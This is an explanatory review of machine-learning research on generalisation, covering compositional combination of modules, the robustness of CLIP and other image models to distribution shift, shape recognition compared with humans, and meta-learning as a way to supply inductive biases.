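With the original functions, the final-answer networks' apparent generalisation largely disappeared when no test sequence had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was then 4%, compared with about 70% when every test sequence had one. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs. When they required agreement on 95%, accuracy with supposedly no equivalents in training was 84%, because many partial equivalents remained in the training data. Separating whole groups of related sequences might also change which functions training covers well, so the random tables are the cleaner evidence.

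Pruthi and colleagues also varied what they call module coverage, meaning how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in the test match those in training. For each position in a sequence, they calculated

$$D = \sum_i P_{\text{test}}(i)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(i)}{P_{\text{train}}(i)}$$

where $P(i)$ is how often function $i$ occupies that position, and averaged the results. $D$ is 0 when the frequencies match. With two functions, if one comes first in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences, $D$ for that position is about 1.8. As the average increased, accuracy fell steadily, even for the networks that had learned from intermediate strings. Those networks also did much worse on sequences whose length was far from the training length. Intermediate steps evidently don't remove the need for coverage.

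The same effect may inflate the scores of larger models. In a case study, Pruthi and colleagues further trained the language model Llama 3-8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when this training included other programs that did the same job as those in the test, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the programs' function names with random strings didn't change this pattern. Real programs differ in many ways at once, and they don't claim that equivalence between training and test programs is the only cause.

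### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | How the parts combine | Number of parts | Results on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redhardt and colleagues | Weighted sum | 8 to 32 modules | Nearly perfect with enough training tasks |
| Uselis and colleagues | Two properties of a picture | From 3 values each | Drops of 27% to 95% with 3 values; above 90% accuracy on most datasets with most pairs in training |
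| COGITAO | Sequence | 3 transformations at a time | 0% to 0.1% for new pairs |
| Pruthi and colleagues, random tables | Sequence | 6 functions | 0% from final answers, nearly perfect with intermediate strings |

Network size probably does not explain why COGITAO's networks failed, since they failed with 25 million parameters and an MLP with four layers of 1,024 units has only roughly 3 million. COGITAO marks a grid as wrong if a single cell is wrong, but that does not fully explain the failures either. In the experiment with moving and rotating, the networks got only 29% to 46% of the cells belonging to objects right for new pairs.

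The number of parts probably matters more. A network can easily memorise a few combinations of three transformations, so it gains little by learning each transformation separately. Memorising gets harder with 16 or 32 modules. Del Río and colleagues' network likewise began to name the shapes of withheld blocks when the number of colours rose from 8 to 216. COGITAO's scaling tests added examples and parameters but kept the number of transformations at three, so they provide little evidence on this point. COGITAO has 28 transformations, which allow 784 ordered pairs, and training on a few hundred of those pairs would be a much better test of Redhardt and colleagues' claim.

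How the parts combine also matters. A weighted sum takes one round of addition, in any order. In a sequence, the second operation needs the result of the first, which a network doesn't see if it is trained only on final answers. Pruthi and colleagues got scores of zero even after training on most of the possible sequences, so wide coverage of combinations was not enough there. The network also needed intermediate results, or perhaps a design that reuses the same operation at every step.

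Redhardt and colleagues also told their network which modules each task used, or gave it enough examples to work this out, whereas an image network has to discover from the pixels that colour and shape are separate. This difference might explain why six linked pairs out of nine were too few, but no experiment here varies it alone.

### When nobody can list the parts

In all these experiments, the researchers made the modules, so they have a list of the parts and can check that each appears often enough and that no group is isolated. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that for real data the underlying process is mostly unknown, and that finding training data with suitable coverage is an open problem. A company that wants a model to recombine legal arguments or surgical techniques can't count how often each part occurs if nobody agrees on what the parts are.

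Collecting everything available doesn't guarantee coverage either. Uselis and colleagues looked for adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images. Most possible pairs were missing, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. A thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns make 10 million pairs. If a model needed to see three-quarters of them, the same share that the small image networks needed, no realistic collection would be enough. If the necessary share falls as the number of parts grows, as in Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, an ordinary web collection might be enough for common words, though rare ones would still be a problem. Nobody has established which of these holds for photographs.

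For sequences, someone also has to supply the intermediate results. This is easy for computer programs, since a computer can record every step as it runs the program. For a doctor's diagnosis or an engineer's design, people would have to write down steps they normally keep in their heads.

The list of parts also keeps growing. Adding a seventeenth module to the sixteen creates 120 new sets of three, none of which appear in the old training data. The network has to see each new module in several combinations before it can use that module in the rest. A person who has just learned the word "dax" doesn't need those extra examples, and a network might not need them either if earlier training had taught it how new words behave. Meta-learning for compositionality aims to provide that training.

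## What makes models robust to new kinds of images and materials?

The difference between a photograph and a pencil sketch, or between a stock photo of a kettle and a snapshot of one in a messy kitchen, cannot be described by a list of parts. To study these natural shifts, researchers test a model on two sets of images that cover the same categories but were collected differently, and compare its accuracy on the two.

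### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

The usual test is ImageNet, whose photographs belong to 1,000 categories. It has several shifted versions. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure as the original. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds.

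A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted tests too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the model is good in general. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020, called effective robustness, that removes this influence. Researchers plot the two accuracies of many ImageNet-trained models against each other and fit a line. Let $\beta(a)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a standard accuracy of $a$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

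$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

If models that score 75% on the standard test usually score 60% on the shifted one, a new model that scores 75% and 70% has an effective robustness of 10 points. If models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 65% on the shifted one, a new model with those same scores has no effective robustness, even though it does better on both tests than the usual model with 75% standard accuracy.

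For years, almost nothing improved a model's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on new kinds of images beyond what its accuracy on familiar ones would predict. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier evaluation of several hundred models in which changing the architecture, the training algorithm or the size of the training set mostly made no difference to effective robustness. This was equally discouraging for people who hoped for a better design and people who hoped that more images of the same kind would help.

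CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is more accurate on shifted data than other models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6. It also loses much less accuracy than they do on many other shifts.

### Why CLIP left the line

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in many ways. It trained on 400 million images from the web, with captions instead of category labels. Its contrastive loss function pulls the internal numbers for a picture towards those for its own caption and away from those for other captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with written prompts such as "a photo of a dog". OpenAI's researchers had already found that the model's architecture and size didn't affect its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined the other possible explanations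 for its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To isolate the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one network on these captions and another on the category labels of the same photographs. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's. The researchers then copied the text-reading half of OpenAI's trained CLIP into the caption-trained network as a starting point. This improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

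Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a varied set of images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this collection have some effective robustness. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. They then taught it the ImageNet categories with the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one category.

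| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then category names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The network without a language model had about the same effective robustness as CLIP. So captions seem to have helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on a huge variety of images that nobody had sorted into categories.

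The contrastive loss didn't explain the gain either. Networks trained on ImageNet alone with various contrastive losses stayed close to the line. Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size by citing earlier studies in which training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

Their test of the prompts shows that effective robustness is only informative alongside accuracy, because a model can gain it by getting worse. In over a hundred experiments, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Suppose models usually lose 15 points on the new images, whatever their accuracy. If a model that scores 75% on the original images and 60% on the new ones replaces half its answers with guesses among 1,000 categories, its scores fall to about 37.5% and 30%. The usual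 loss would put the second score at 22.5%, so the model has gained 7.5 points of effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. They varied the captions and the loss function while holding the images fixed, which gives strong evidence against either as the main cause. Their evidence for diversity is less direct because the experiments compare whole collections of images. This shows that the choice of collection matters, but doesn't identify the property that makes one better. Further training on a narrow collection can also undo the benefit. Fang and colleagues note that another group found effective robustness declined almost steadily as models were fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task.

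### Adding a source can dilute robustness

If robustness comes mainly from diversity, combining sources should help. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with six web collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images each. No source was best on every shift. Models trained on images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo agency, were the most robust on sketches, and those trained on images from the discussion site Reddit were the most robust on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources fell on the same line.

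The researchers then mixed the Flickr images of YFCC with images from LAION. With 7.5 million images from each, the mixture's line lay between the lines for 15 million images from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the mixture's line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. The line stayed in between when they used all 30 million images, so the dilution doesn't arise just because each source contributes fewer images. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave results on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture.

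"Dilution" here refers to effective robustness, so a larger mixture can still raise a model's accuracy on both tests by moving it further along the intermediate line. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect may also prefer a mixture that is fairly good on all of them to a source that is best on one. But the result is evidence against the idea that collecting all available data will make models robust, which is how people often understand the case for scaling.

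*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, by Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), compares how 84 CLIP models and 127 models trained without captions handle different kinds of unusual images. The CLIP models were more robust to six of ten types of variation, including unusual colours, textures and sizes, but less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects. CLIP models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better than those trained on OpenAI's own collection, but handled unusual poses and backgrounds worse. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so adding more images from one source evidently didn't change which variations a model handled relatively well.

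### Where architecture makes a difference

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that only data matters. They assembled training images for 100 ImageNet categories from several sources and used them to compare designs under equal conditions, including ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S-16, a vision transformer with slightly fewer parameters. The table gives accuracy on the standard test, then average accuracy on four shifted tests.

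| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|
| About 120,000, one source, 100 categories | 87.0%, 42.4% | 71.3%, 25.6% |
| About 1.2 million, several sources, same 100 categories | 90.8%, 65.5% | 82.3%, 46.4% |
| About 1.2 million, ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 95.6%, 50.5% | 94.2%, 47.4% |
| About 12 million, larger version of ImageNet | 93.9%, 53.8% | 95.7%, 54.3% |

When trained on 120,000 images, the convolutional network was 17 points ahead on the shifted tests. But it was also 16 points ahead on the standard test, so much of its advantage on the shifted tests seems to reflect better accuracy overall. With 12 million images, the advantage disappeared. This fits the scaling view that built-in structure, such as convolution, matters less as data grow.

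In the two middle rows, the ResNet-50 trained on several sources scored 5 points lower on the standard test and 15 points higher on the shifted tests than the one trained on about the same number of ImageNet images. The variety of sources can't be assumed to be the only cause, because all the images from the several sources belonged to the 100 categories in the test, whereas most of ImageNet's did not. Still, training on ten times more images from the larger ImageNet closed only 3 points of that 15-point gap.

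When Feuer and colleagues expanded the mixed collection to 2.4 million images, their ResNet-50 matched the robustness of a CLIP model that used the same image network but was trained on 400 million images. The test had only 100 categories, and the training images matched them. A model can therefore be robust on a narrow task without hundreds of millions of training images, if someone can gather varied examples of that task.

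Larger networks generally did better, but only slightly when data were scarce, and with 120,000 images or fewer the extra parameters could make performance worse. Size and robustness were more clearly correlated among more than 650 public models. Only 86 of those models had over 100 million parameters, but 54 of them ranked among the 100 most robust.

The most striking evidence for architecture comes from two of these public models, both trained on ImageNet alone. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, averaged 25% on sketches, while VOLO, a newer attention-based design, averaged 55%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, VGG-16 scored 20% and VOLO 71%. Feuer and colleagues point out that the old line predates such models and no longer holds for every model and every shift. But VOLO also used newer training methods, and they acknowledge that a survey of finished models can't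 separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

Their main measure is average accuracy on the shifted tests, while the earlier studies used effective robustness. This difference explains part of the disagreement. An architecture that raises accuracy on both the original and shifted tests along the line improves average accuracy but not effective robustness. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would care about average accuracy, but effective robustness is more useful for explaining why models fail on shifted images.

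Architecture can also matter for one kind of shift but not others. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models with convolutional image networks were more stable than those with transformers on images with simulated three-dimensional effects such as near focus and motion blur.

### Were the shifted images really new?

Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for models trained on web data. This makes the effective robustness of these models harder to interpret. CLIP's high scores on sketches may only mean that its training data contained sketches.

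Mayilvahanan and colleagues found millions of renditions in LAION and tested their effect by removing them. They built one training set of natural images and another of renditions, each with no images in the style of its corresponding tests. CLIP models trained on these sets again struggled with unfamiliar styles. They conclude that "large-scale data merely obscures the issue", which remains unsolved.

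Fang and colleagues were right that the training images explain CLIP's robustness, but for sketches and paintings this seems to be largely because those images included sketches and paintings. This may not matter to a user, since a model that has seen sketches does recognise them, but it makes CLIP's scores much weaker evidence that scale enables networks to handle styles they have never seen.

Style can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs and CLIP still lost only half the usual amount of accuracy on it. The web may cover more viewpoints, backgrounds and kinds of camera than ImageNet, but the style-filtering experiment wasn't designed to test this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mixed natural images and renditions in different proportions and found ratios that worked best across several styles. So the balance of a training set matters as well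 as its range, much as it did when Nguyen and colleagues mixed their sources.

How well the training data covers the objects themselves also matters. Feuer and colleagues started with 15 million YFCC images and removed every image whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet category, leaving about 10 million. They trained one CLIP-style model on the full set and another on the filtered set.

| Training images | 100 varied categories | 100 dog breeds |
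|---|---|---|
| All 15 million | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 million without category names | 32.9% | 3.4% |

The model still recognised a third of the pictures in the varied categories, although no caption had named those categories and random guessing would give 1%. Feuer and colleagues suggest that it guesses better when the categories are dissimilar. A model might identify a category it has no name for by ruling out the others, which works for a missile and a bowl of mashed potato but not for two kinds of terrier. The filter checked only captions, so pictures of the objects may have remained under other descriptions. The training set was also a third smaller. Even so, the model lost more than half its accuracy, which suggests that apparently general knowledge of objects depends heavily on having seen them named.

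Web collections also cover some objects far more than others. When Fang and colleagues sorted part of YFCC by category, the most common category had 280,351 images and the rarest had one.

### Materials that only look unfamiliar

The same confusion between new and merely unusual inputs arises in materials science, where models predict a compound's properties from its composition and structure. To test generalisation, researchers commonly withhold materials from training by a simple rule, such as all those that contain a certain element or have a certain crystal symmetry. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025) examined how unfamiliar the withheld materials really are.

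On many of these tests, all kinds of model did well, including boosted trees. A boosted tree model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which sorts materials by whether some value exceeds a threshold. Its prediction stays constant beyond the last threshold, so it can't continue a trend. The tests on which it did well therefore probably don't require much extrapolation.

Li and colleagues confirmed this by mapping the test materials by their numerical descriptors. Most lay in regions that the training data covered well. Even when an element is absent from the training data, its compounds can closely resemble those of its neighbours in the periodic table. The models did poorly on the tests whose materials lay outside those regions.

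On those difficult tests, more training data or longer training improved predictions little and sometimes made them worse. This departs from the usual scaling trend but is consistent with the mathematics of distribution shift. A model that fits familiar materials more closely may rely more on a rule that fails on unfamiliar ones.

Averaging over all the tests would suggest that the models generalise well and that scaling helps. Li and colleagues argue that such averaging has led researchers to overestimate both. As with the convex hull, though, which materials count as covered depends on the numbers chosen to describe them, so a better description might bring some of the distant ones closer. The result therefore shows that more of the same data and training did not help with those materials, but it doesn't rule out other approaches.

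### Objects reduced to their outlines

Outlines and silhouettes are a useful test of what image models have learned, because people recognise them easily even though they lack colour and texture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, published in 2018, found that the networks of the time used some shape information in silhouettes but did far worse than people. One explanation it offers is that these networks don't separate an object from its background, so they would treat the contour of a cat as no more important than the contour of a stripe on its fur.

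Years of larger datasets and new designs have not closed the gap. In September 2026, a team led by Mugihiko Kato and Biyu He of New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks of very different designs and training methods. According to the news agency dpa's report, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes, reduced others to a texture such as fur, and made others from many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but destroyed the overall outline.

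No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. In another experiment, the team filled the outlines with small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

Models trained on both images and text resembled people more closely on the whole, but not when the overall shape was disturbed or shown by itself. These models are less human-like than people often assume, despite training on enormous numbers of photographs taken by humans, as He pointed out in a remark that Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also reported.

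The crosses are a less clear test than the black silhouettes because they add a misleading texture. A network that can recognise the outline may still give the wrong answer because it relies more on the texture. A similar objection applies to well-known older experiments with hybrid images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which suggested that networks classify by texture and people by shape. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that its researchers and colleagues in Trento found weaknesses in that design. The researchers instead suppress shape, texture or colour separately and measure how far accuracy falls, so the model doesn't have to choose between conflicting cues. However, the networks also fell short on the plain silhouettes, which contain no competing texture.

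Commercial chatbots may already do better on simple cases. Researchers at the University of Auckland gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests, and the models recognised an outline of a banana and a silhouette of a bear (Inside Government, 2026). The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that they were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes. These results don't contradict the New York study, which used different images and compared networks with people. Drawings of bananas are also more common on the web than unfamiliar shapes, so we would expect these results if the models recognise silhouettes largely because they have seen many.

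It is still unclear whether a new architecture or different training would make models more robust. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues for both architectures and learning methods that combine local texture with the overall arrangement of parts. There is some evidence that training matters. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models tend to rely on shape, but do so less after further training on ImageNet, with the architecture unchanged.

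A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented outlines of everyday objects. Ferra.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам*, which appears to be a report of the same research, says that people remained accurate even when as little as 35% of an outline was visible. Many networks did no better than guessing, and only those that had trained on huge sets of images and then adapted to the task came close to human performance.

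People tend to join fragments that point in the same direction into a single contour, and some networks trained to do the same got better results. The researchers think people learn this ability from experience rather than being born with it. If so, a network might learn it that way too, though people evidently learn more efficiently from experience. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) describes a study in which even preschool children recognised objects much better than the leading image models of the time.

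## Can training data supply the assumptions an architecture would build in?

If people learn from experience to join fragments into a contour, then their experience with familiar objects helps them with objects they have never seen. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, aims for the same effect in a network. The network trains on thousands of small tasks instead of one large one, and each task has a few examples to learn from and a few questions to answer. Whatever the tasks have in common can then become the network's inductive bias, without anyone building it into the architecture.

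*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes two forms of meta-learning. In the first, meta-training finds good starting weights, from which the network learns each new task by ordinary training. In the second, the weights stay fixed after meta-training, and the network learns a new task only by processing its examples as input.

### A stream of invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used the second form to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each small task, or episode, has its own tiny language, in which invented words stand for rows of coloured circles. In the language they used for testing, "dax" is a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words are functions:

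- "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of whatever stands on either side, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

Someone who has worked this out from examples can also interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which is blue, green, red, green.

The network receives a set of solved instructions together with a new one, and has to output the circles for the new one. The word meanings and function rules change in the next episode, so remembering what "dax" meant is useless. Across 100,000 training episodes, a general method of working out meanings from the examples and combining them helps. The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no symbolic component.

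A program generated the languages, each with three functions and four words for circles. Each function took one or two arguments, and its rule was a string of up to eight pieces made from them. Two arguments allow 510 such strings, so three two-argument functions allow over 100 million combinations, even before the program assigns words and colours. The training episodes therefore covered a tiny part of what the program could generate, and the researchers kept the test language out of them.

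The researchers gave the same test to 25 people, who saw 14 solved instructions and answered 10 new ones. People were right 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained networks scored 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers from its output probabilities, and 100% when they took its most probable answer. When an instruction called for a longer row of circles than any in the solved examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

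The network also made some of people's typical mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one circle as if none were a function. But the researchers had mixed such mistakes into the training answers about as often as people made them. A control experiment is more informative. A second network trained on episodes in the same format, but every question repeated one of the solved instructions, so it only had to copy. It predicted people's answers far worse, so practice at combining words evidently mattered.

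Lake and Baroni then tested meta-learning on SCAN and on COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For both, they created episodes by shuffling the meanings of the existing words. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for the same basic transformer design with and without meta-learning.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
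| SCAN, new commands with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Shuffling the words teaches the network that words of the same type are interchangeable, much as rotated copies of a molecule teach it that orientation doesn't matter. In both cases a person knew the regularity and wrote it into the data. But shuffling doesn't produce longer commands or new sentence structures. The meta-trained network got every answer wrong on the SCAN test with longer outputs and on three COGS tests with new structures.

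The good result on longer rows of circles is consistent with this, because training episodes included rows of up to eight circles. A row could therefore be longer than the solved examples beside it but no longer than rows the network had seen in training.

### Turning a prior into training data

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any data arrive. It then favours hypotheses that have a high prior probability and fit the data. In a 2022 model by Yang and Piantadosi, the hypotheses are small programs that generate strings of letters, and shorter programs have a higher prior probability. Given only "a", "aa" and "aaa", the model favours "any number of a's", because that program is shorter than one that lists the three strings. It can learn many such patterns from ten examples or fewer. But searching through programs takes between a minute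 and a week for each artificial language and isn't feasible for English.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer such a prior to an LSTM through its training data. They wrote a generator that invents languages by combining a few operations, such as joining pieces, choosing between them, repeating them, and keeping two parts of a string in step, which they call synchrony. Languages that need fewer operations come up more often.

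They used the form of meta-learning that finds starting weights. In each of 25,000 episodes, a copy of the LSTM trained on strings from one language, and the researchers then measured its error on other strings from that language. With a single training step per episode, the aim would be to find the starting weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{L}\left[\ell_L^{\text{test}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_L^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right)\right]$$

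where $L$ is a language from the generator, $\ell_L$ is the error on its strings and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The expression inside the brackets is the error after the copy has learned, so $\theta$ need not be good at any language itself. It only has to be a good place to start learning one.

The researchers tested the network on Yang and Piantadosi's 56 languages, all of which they had withheld from meta-training, according to an earlier version of the paper (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023). The network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model, while the same LSTM with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. The meta-trained network learned each language in at most five minutes.

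McCoy and Griffiths checked that they had transferred the assumptions they intended by removing single operations from the generator. Removing repetition made the network much worse on eight languages that require it, while removing synchrony did no comparable harm. On eight languages that require both, removing either one hurt performance. The choice of training languages thus controlled what the network could learn quickly.

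English was a harder test, because it has thousands of words and none of the artificial languages had more than ten symbols. The researchers trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point. Meta-training lowered it only from 19.75 to 19.66. The gain was larger when data were scarce. In the 2023 version, a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text improved from 57.4 to 51.2.

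Meta-training on repetition also helped with nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". McCoy and Griffiths had predicted that synchrony would make the network more responsive to repeated sentences. The network did become more responsive, but it did so just as much when they left synchrony out, so their explanation was wrong. They conclude that the transferred bias is reliable within the range of the meta-training languages and less predictable beyond it.

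### A preference or a mechanism?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that meta-training gives a network a preference for simplicity. They created 5,000 artificial languages and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If the networks had absorbed a preference from their mix of training languages, the second group should have learned new languages less well, but both groups improved by about the same amount.

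They then meta-trained LSTMs on a single language, changing only which symbols it used from one episode to the next. In one such language, each string has some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. Training on this language helped the network learn other languages as much as training on the collection of 5,000 did. Training on a language that doesn't require counting, such as one whose strings contain only a's, gave little or no consistent benefit.

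Goodale and colleagues propose that meta-training gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, that later training can reuse. If so, an architecture that can't form a counter should gain nothing from meta-training. Theorists have shown that GRUs, which are recurrent networks similar to LSTMs, can't count in the same way, and GRUs gained nothing from the same meta-training. The evidence is indirect, since Goodale and colleagues didn't look for counters inside the networks. But if they are right, data can replace a specially designed mechanism only in an architecture that can form that mechanism. McCoy and Griffiths likewise found that their method worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs, which they attribute to LSTMs being better at some of the operations involved.

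An assumption learned from data may also fade with further training. Training can change good starting weights, but it cannot remove rotation symmetry that a designer has built into a network. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, point out that McCoy and Griffiths gave the network only 6 to 15 passes through the small training set for each test language. When Tarshish and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the error on the training strings kept falling while the error on a million test strings rose. The rise was clearest for languages in which few test strings had occurred in training.

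Well and colleagues argue that the network therefore never had a prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the data however long it runs, whereas this network's later training never refers back to its starting weights. One possible defence is that stopping early acts much like a prior because it keeps the network near those weights. A 2018 theorem supports this, but only for simple linear models under particular assumptions. Others use "Bayesian" more loosely. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) recommends meta-learning as a way to approximate Bayesian inference where exact calculation is infeasible. Whether or not this kind of bias counts as a prior, a developer who relies on it has to know when to stop training.

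The comment also tests extrapolation directly. McCoy and Griffiths had scored their network on the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which are usually in the training data. Well and colleagues used the language in which $n$ a's precede $n$ b's, and checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right moment for every $n$ up to 1,000.

| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | Largest $n$ with the end in the right place |
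|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

Beyond these points, the network ended its strings too early, by a growing margin. With 1,000 strings, Yang and Piantadosi's model found the exact rule, which works for every $n$. An LSTM can represent that rule, so the architecture isn't what prevents the network from generalising.

The network clearly failed to learn the rule exactly. Still, after ten strings with no $n$ above 4, it counted correctly to 51. How much of this extrapolation came from meta-training is uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include an LSTM with random starting weights. A ten-thousandfold increase in examples didn't raise the limit, but in the version with a's, b's and c's, the same increase raised it from 21 to 82.

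### Two pretrained models on the sine task

Pretraining on a large dataset can also give a model assumptions that nobody designed for a particular task. Aguilar and colleagues tested two pretrained models on their sine task, whose examples lie between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and whose test points lie between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. TimesFM is a forecasting model pretrained on time series, and TabPFN is a model for tabular data pretrained on synthetic tables. Both take the examples as input and predict without updating their weights. The table shows their errors outside the training range.

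| Model | Raw input | Sine and cosine supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |

TimesFM continued the wave fairly well, although the user did not specify that it repeats. It had apparently acquired the assumption of periodicity that the network trained from scratch lacked. TabPFN also lacked this assumption and did worse than that network, but its predictions became almost perfect once the user supplied the periodic features.

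The researchers then gave TimesFM values of the ninth-degree polynomial that closely follows the sine within the training range. TimesFM still continued them as a sine, with a forecast within 9.5% of the sine and 99.8% off the polynomial that had produced the data. It did no worse than the network trained from scratch or TabPFN, which were also off by about 100%, so its assumption of a cycle did little harm by comparison, though it didn't help. Expecting cycles is sensible, since daily and yearly rhythms are common in measured series and few series follow a ninth-degree polynomial. But someone whose data is an exception would get a plausible forecast with no warning that it was wrong.

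Aguilar and colleagues explain that TabPFN keeps its predictions within the range of the answers it has been given. This does no harm with sine and cosine, which map new inputs into the same range as the old ones, but it does with logarithms. In the task with $x^2$, TabPFN's error was 85.4% with logarithms and 80.3% without them, whereas TimesFM's was 28.3% with logarithms. Pretraining on many tables had not taught TabPFN to continue a trend. The two models also differ in architecture and in how they receive their input, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference in error comes from the pretraining data.

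### Does the boundary only move?

The main objection is that a meta-trained network still fails on tasks unlike its training tasks, just as an ordinary network fails on examples unlike its training examples. Lake and Baroni accept this. They say meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question in it is unlike the solved examples, but doesn't enable a standard network to handle episodes that are themselves out of distribution.

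The earlier argument about two functions that agree on the training range also applies to methods of learning. Two methods can give the same answers in every training episode and different answers elsewhere. For example, one network might repeat a circle as many times as a rule requires, while another can do so only up to eight times. Episodes with at most eight circles can't distinguish the two networks, no matter how many episodes there are.

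One could reasonably reply that the limited range of tasks a network can handle may include all those that matter in practice. The 100,000 training languages prepared Lake and Baroni's network for a language drawn from many millions of possible ones, and their best network could also infer some rules absent from meta-training. In Goodale and colleagues' experiments, one well-chosen language prepared an LSTM for several others. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports that meta-training also enabled a network to handle new combinations of colours and animals in tasks it had not seen. Lake and Baroni suggest that suitable episodes might also teach a network to produce longer outputs, and that developers could alternate a language model's ordinary training with episodes that keep introducing new words.

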